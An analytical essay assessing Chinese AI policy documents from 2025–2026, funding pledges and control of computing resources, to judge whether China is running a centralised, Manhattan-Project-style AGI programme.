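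The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies keep control of their research, and the accord doesn't commit them to reaching AGI for the government or by any date.

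## Chinese AI policy in 2025 and 2026, and whether it is an AGI megaproject

On the afternoon of 25 April 2025, the Politburo heard and discussed a lecture on AI by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Xinhua's Chinese report (2025), Xi Jinping told the members that in developing AI, China must 充分发挥新型举国体制优势, or make full use of the strengths of the new whole-nation system. Xi had the power to order what scientists and newspaper editors had been asking for since 2023.

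In the same sentence, Xi also instructed China to rely on itself and to 突出应用导向, which Xinhua translates as "prioritize practical application". The headline of Xinhua's Chinese report included applications but not the whole-nation system. A foreign writer who quotes only the start of the sentence can make it sound like an order to mobilise for AGI.

Xi told officials to concentrate effort on the high-end chips and basic software that AI runs on. His phrase, 集中力量 ("concentrate our efforts" in CSET's translation of the Xinhua report), is the first half of the Party's old slogan about concentrating strength to do big things. He also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, an innovation system led by companies, and early warning of AI's risks. The Xinhua report doesn't mention *tongyong* AI, which the Politburo had endorsed two years earlier.

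Some foreign accounts are more dramatic. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* says the session elevated AI as "a decisive technology for national power", with the phrase in quotation marks. Those words aren't in Xinhua's report, in which Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. But official reports of Politburo sessions are summaries, and their editors could easily have left out a sensitive remark about AGI, so the policies that followed are better evidence of what Xi wanted.

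### The AI+ initiative

In August 2025 the State Council issued China's main AI policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It aims to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

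The drafters did not explain what the 70 per cent is a share of. They count connected cars, AI phones, home appliances and wearables as smart devices, so China could make some progress towards the target as people replace their old phones. The target also sets no minimum capability for the AI, so China could reach 90 per cent with models no better than today's. A laboratory could also build AGI that hardly anyone used.

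Neither 新型举国体制 (the "new whole-nation system") nor 通用人工智能 (*tongyong* AI) appears in the Chinese text. The first omission is surprising because Xi had applied the whole-nation system to AI only four months before. The government made the National Development and Reform Commission responsible for overall coordination and told regions and ministries to adapt the policy to their own conditions. China normally runs industrial policy this way, though it would be a poor way to run a crash programme.

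The policy does include some frontier research. Officials promised to support basic theory, new model architectures and several technical routes at once, and wanted faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. All of this would help someone trying to build AGI. The drafters also wanted 超常规 ("unconventional" or "extraordinary") ways of training leading AI researchers.

Lower-level officials mostly took up the adoption targets. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up policy translated by CSET, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the national goal of more than 90 per cent adoption by 2030 and sets a local goal of an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. These targets give Chongqing officials who want a promotion good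 reason to count AI agents but little reason to fund AGI research.

### "Extraordinary measures" in the five-year plan

The CCP Central Committee (2025) adopted recommendations for China's 2026–30 priorities on 23 October 2025. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the full version, *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), on 12 March 2026.

In October, one sentence called for improving the new whole-nation system and taking "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six fields: integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI came three paragraphs later, under digital development.

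The March text splits that sentence. It puts the new whole-nation system at the opening of a chapter on original innovation and key core technologies, and the extraordinary measures in the chapter's first section, with the same six fields. The second section covers frontier science and lists AI first, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. AI therefore now comes under the new whole-nation system, but the text does not name it among the targets of the extraordinary measures.

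| Text | New whole-nation system | "Extraordinary measures" | *Tongyong* AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Applied directly to AI | Absent | Absent |
| AI+ document, August 2025 | Absent | Absent, apart from "unconventional" training of AI researchers | Absent |
| Party recommendations, October 2025 | Tied to six fields, without AI | Tied to the same six fields | Absent |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Heads a chapter that includes AI | Tied to the same six fields | A clause on exploring ways to develop it |

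English-language coverage quickly lost this distinction. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China was pledging extraordinary measures to become a global leader in AI and quantum technology. The plan's list does end with 等, which can mean "and so on", so the drafters did not rule AI out. Two of the six fields, chips and basic software, are also the parts of AI that Xi had wanted to concentrate on.

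Even so, the list looks much more like a response to foreign sanctions than a plan for AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the measures as a way to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) said it was unclear what "extraordinary measures" meant when the recommendations came out, but expected a more aggressive effort to replace foreign products.

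The measures could involve methods described in the plan. Officials want a special mechanism for moving talented people to major tasks, as the Manhattan Project did. They also want three methods that are more like Olympic selection than the Manhattan Project: more open challenges, "horse races" (赛马) in which rival teams compete, and funding that arrives only after a team has delivered.

### *Tongyong* AI in the plan

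The plan's chapter on computing power, algorithms and data includes an instruction to explore paths for developing *tongyong* AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径), after a list of technologies that includes AI agents and robots. This is a real change from the October recommendations, which did not mention *tongyong* AI. But like the Politburo's sentence in 2023, the instruction has no target, date, budget or responsible agency.

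A less prominent line elsewhere in the plan is in one way stronger. In a box on frontier science, under brain research, the drafters call for China to build (构建) a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This supports the argument of Hannas and his colleagues that foreigners who watch only large language models could overlook other Chinese routes to AGI. But the same entry also covers new treatments for brain diseases, and other entries in the box include fusion power, a deep-sea space station and reusable heavy rockets. The leadership evidently wants research on general intelligence as one of many ambitious goals.

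The plan's most important passage for AGI may be its instruction to officials to study the case for building (论证建设) ultra-large-scale computing clusters. An AGI project based on large models would need such clusters, but so would an effort to build better chatbots, and as of March 2026 the government had not publicly committed to building one. The same section calls for market-based construction and operation of computing centres, and for cheaper computing for small companies.

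Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) notes that the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits, and concludes that Beijing has put AI and computing at the centre of its technology strategy. That is probably right, but many of the mentions are about using AI in schools, clinics, farms, tourism and disaster relief. None of the plan's 20 headline targets concerns how capable Chinese AI should become. The closest target is for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 per cent of the economy in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030.

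### Johnson's case that AGI is a top priority

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that the policies are mostly about applications, but thinks other analysts draw the wrong conclusion from this. In an October 2025 article on AGI, he calls the pursuit of AGI a "top-priority project" in an increasingly centralised planning system. He argues that the Party's strategy rests on two "inseparable pillars", frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy. In his view, frontier research lets China control general intelligence without depending on foreigners, and wide use brings growth and political legitimacy.

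On this view, the new whole-nation system connects the pillars. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Johnson therefore sees AGI and applications as parts of a single, state-directed project, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which one Beijing prefers. He denies that the strategy is a "quixotic moonshot".

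Johnson traces the project from the 2017 AI plan through local experiments to national policy. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software set up a centre for AGI software. In April 2025 Shanghai started an AGI programme covering robots, scientific research, spatial intelligence, groups of AI systems and brain-inspired methods. The programme's title suggests the city was using an open challenge, one of the new whole-nation system's standard tools. Xi spoke to the Politburo four days after the date of Shanghai's notice, and Johnson regards the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

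Johnson is right that a focus on applications doesn't rule out pursuing AGI. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's ChatGPT for everyday tasks, yet few would conclude that OpenAI has no interest in AGI. A Chinese company can also fund research with income from ordinary customers, and make its agents more capable by learning from how those customers use them. ChinaTalk's Skeptic jokes that AI+ means "AI + literally anything but AGI", which describes only the policy's emphasis.

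### Where the argument goes wrong

Several of Johnson's main inferences depend on reading AGI into documents about something broader. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for industry-specific models and 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models, such as the ones behind chatbots). Johnson concludes from this that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of China's industrial policy.

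The five-year plan is good evidence against treating "*tongyong* AI" and "general-purpose models" as equivalent terms. In neighbouring sentences, the National People's Congress called for China to *explore* paths to *tongyong* AI and to *promote* general-purpose models alongside specialised ones. Chinese companies had already released dozens of general-purpose models, so officials would have little need to explore how to develop AGI if those models were AGI.

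A smaller problem is that Johnson says the State Council's AI+ document urges companies to build businesses "with operating logics rooted in general intelligence". The Chinese phrase, 基于人工智能, means "based on artificial intelligence", without the word "general", and CSET's translation also has "based on AI". Johnson also says, based on the document's targets for smart devices and agents, that the government had made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but that definition of AGI could include an office assistant that books flights.

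Johnson also relies on a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this speech and DeepSeek's success to show that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Wu was speaking for a private company, which had reason to impress its shareholders. Officials may well have agreed with him, but Johnson would need a statement from one of them to show it.

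Johnson's underlying argument is hard to test. He believes that the 2017 plan included general intelligence in its idea of "new generation AI", so he can read later statements about frontier AI as statements about AGI even when they don't use the term. A Politburo report would therefore support his view whether or not it mentioned AGI.

He predicted more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Five months later, the plan's chapter on computing power and algorithms set no numerical target for computing power or model capability, though it did call for a system to assess models. Officials have set firm numbers only for the use of agents, in AI+ and its local versions, as one would expect if they cared most about adoption.

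Johnson's evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state support AGI research, and that the leadership sees no conflict between such research and spreading AI through the economy. But it doesn't show that AGI ranks above the many other goals in the same documents, or that one authority directs the work.

### ChinaTalk's debate

ChinaTalk reached almost the opposite conclusion in its staged debate of early 2025. Its anonymous author judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push". Senior officials cared about AI as one of many technologies and usually discussed it in connection with things like industrial automation.

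The Believer had some good evidence. Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

The Skeptic replied that makers of hardware, such as Huawei and BYD, got the best seats at Xi's meeting. Li's annual report to the legislature then promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. The Skeptic also quoted Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Party's science and technology commission, as saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. The Believer called this diplomatic rhetoric, and it may have been. Baidu's experience in 2023 is harder to dismiss. The company had to wait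 months for new rules and a licence before releasing its chatbot to the public, and a government in a desperate race would probably have let it go ahead.

The ChinaTalk debate and Johnson's article partly address different questions. The debate was about whether China's leaders believed that AGI was likely within years and were racing to get there. Johnson asked whether AGI had a place in China's long-term strategy. If a government saw AGI as a distant but desirable goal, supported some research and spent most of its effort on factories, both would be largely right. They clearly disagree about whether the effort is centralised, and ChinaTalk has the better evidence on that question.

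Its verdict is dated in one respect. The author found no sign of a "whole nation" effort to pool resources for AGI, but the debate doesn't cover Xi's use of the phrase in April 2025 or the plan's clause on *tongyong* AI. The author said that radical centralisation of resources, together with a change in official language, could be a sign of a race, and the language has since changed a little.

### Comparing the money

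In January 2025 the Bank of China promised to provide 1 trillion yuan over five years, the biggest Chinese promise in the debate. A month later Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware, which exceeded its total capital spending in the previous decade.

| Organisation | Amount | Yearly average | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion | Loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing for AI and related industries |
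| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Amazon | $77.8 billion in 2024; about $200 billion forecast for 2026 | – | All capital spending, including warehouses |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion in 2024 | – | All capital spending |
| Google | $52.6 billion in 2024; $175–185 billion forecast for 2026 by its parent, Alphabet | – | All capital spending |

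The two Chinese promises together come to about $45 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon alone told investors in February 2026 it expected to spend that year. This total isn't China's AI budget, because a bank loan isn't a grant and the two promises may overlap. Alibaba could borrow from the Bank of China to build data centres it has already promised. Alibaba also said in September 2025 that it would spend more than its original figure. The American figures include spending that has little to do with AI.

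The Bank of China's programme covers robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and drones as well as AI. The Skeptic adds that Chinese state banks are cautious and prefer mature technologies. The Believer points out that the bank's chairman named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority, so a good part of the money could go to large clusters.

State funding follows a similar pattern. In January 2025 the third phase of the Big Fund, China's state chip fund, helped set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, roughly a sixth of what that third phase had raised. The government has also promised a venture capital fund for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other industries, which it hopes will attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years.

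The state's total investment in AI may be much larger than any of these funds. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan in AI that year, and that about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) would come from the government. If they were right, the Chinese state spent nearly twice as much on AI in 2025 as the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

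This is the best argument for the megaproject claim, and much stronger than a quotation about the whole-nation system. But money alone can't settle the question, because the Chinese and American economies are now so large that both countries can spend as much on an ordinary industrial priority as the US spent on the Manhattan Project. One would also have to show that someone had directed the money to AGI.

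### Who owns the computers and chooses the goals?

In the Manhattan Project, the Army owned the plants even when a company ran them. China's large computing centres have no single owner. Alibaba and other private companies own some, state telecoms companies own others, and local governments have built many more. The five-year plan encourages officials to buy or rent computing services on the market. The state has influence over all these owners and could probably take their chips in an emergency, but there is no public sign that it has done so for an AGI project.

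Most of the laboratories' founders chose to pursue AGI on their own initiative, as Liang did at DeepSeek before he met the premier. State investors can influence a company's direction, but Zhipu, another start-up, already aimed to build AGI when several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025.

Officials do interfere with laboratories' work, and in two reported cases they intervened in the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The company ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. In September the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

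A government that put AGI first would have let DeepSeek use whatever hardware worked best and told companies to buy every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in AI for the sake of its own chip industry. One could reasonably reply that a country can't win a long race with parts its rival can withhold. That would justify planning for a long race, but the Manhattan Project's leaders were in a hurry.

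The laboratories' dependence on foreign data centres is even harder to reconcile with a Manhattan Project. American export controls stop them from importing Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to use such chips in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

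Moonshot's founder is among China's keenest advocates of AGI, yet by late 2026 the company's progress depended on computers outside China that the US government could block it from using. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreign supplies, getting much of its uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, but the Army took possession of the ore and shipped it to the United States. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips abroad leaves them under a foreign company's control and has to worry about what the owners can see.

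The reports also suggest that the Chinese government had not given Moonshot enough domestic chips to replace the ones it rented. The government may have had none to spare, or may have preferred to supply other users. In either case, one of the companies most committed to AGI was getting chips on its own.

### Scoring Chinese AI against the Manhattan Project

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | Chinese AI, late 2026 | Main evidence |
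|---|---|---|
| One objective | No | Goals in six broad areas; *tongyong* AI is something to explore |
| One command | No | A planning agency coordinates AI+; companies run their own laboratories |
| Crash timetable | No | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, with no public date for AGI |
| Secrecy | Mostly no | Public plans and openly available models, though military work is secret |
| Concentration of money and people | Partly | Very large sums, spread over many companies, cities and uses |

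The scores for objective and timetable are the most certain, because officials have published many goals and dates, and none is for AGI. The score for command is less certain, because Ding's commission may have more power over AI than outsiders can see. The regulators' instructions about chips also show that companies listen to Beijing, though telling a company which chips to avoid is a much weaker form of control than telling it what to build.

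China has tightened some secrecy controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities seem to have mainly feared leaks and arrests, and they could have had both fears without an AGI project. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories kept giving their models away, which a secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to do.

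China's secret effort to build an EUV lithography machine scores much higher on the same test. But China has had an AI "megaproject", in the Chinese sense of the word, since 2017, and the new plan promises more national science megaprojects. A foreign journalist could therefore accurately report that China has an AI megaproject and still mislead readers about what it is.

### Could there be a secret programme?

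A serious objection to these scores is that they all use public evidence, and a real Manhattan Project would try to leave none. China has hidden big projects before, and journalists found out about the EUV prototype only months after engineers had finished it. The armed forces would be an obvious place to run an AGI programme. In its October 2025 recommendations, the CCP Central Committee called for an "intelligentised" military system and major defence projects, without giving details.

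The strength of the objection depends on the kind of programme. A few hundred researchers with a new idea and a modest computer could work in a military institute for years without outsiders noticing. Chinese interest in brain-inspired AI makes this a real possibility. Such a group could matter enormously if its idea worked, but it would not be a megaproject, because it would lack the concentration of money and people that made the Manhattan Project unusual.

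A programme to train the largest models would be harder to hide. An advanced AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs around 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Chinese chips would probably need more power for the same work. Satellite images can show a site of that size, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, but not who is using the computers. China is building so many data centres that a secret customer could use an ordinary-looking one without being noticed.

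The lack of evidence should therefore lower one's estimate of the chance of a secret programme, but not to zero. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of one in five and thinks such a programme would have an even chance of staying hidden this long. Seeing no sign of it should lower their estimate to one in nine. Someone who thinks Chinese secrecy is nearly perfect should hardly change their estimate, but they also have no evidence that the programme exists.

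The best sign of a state AGI project might be leading researchers disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin in a letter. If leading researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tsinghua University stopped publishing at about the same time, left their jobs and didn't join competitors, it would be reasonable to suspect a state project. The plan's special mechanism for moving talent to major tasks could provide the legal means to reassign them. One well-known scientist going quiet would be weak evidence, since companies also poach people and tell them to stop publishing.

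Unexplained disruptions in chip supply would be another clue, because China is short of advanced processors and a state programme would have to divert them from other users. Huawei might suddenly fail to deliver to big customers, or cloud companies might cancel services without a commercial explanation, while a large new site with its own power supply had no known user. Investigators could also look for a budget that grew without a stated purpose, or a senior official with new authority over several rival laboratories. A laboratory's decision to stop releasing its models openly would be weaker evidence, because it might just want to charge for them.

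The American rule on overseas data centres could soon test the claim that China runs a Manhattan Project for AGI. If the rule cuts off Moonshot and its competitors, many of them will need Chinese chips at the same time, and there won't be enough. Beijing could let them bid against phone makers, banks and city governments, as it mostly has so far. If officials instead gathered the chips in one place, chose a single laboratory to use them and told the others to send their best people, the claim would be much easier to believe.
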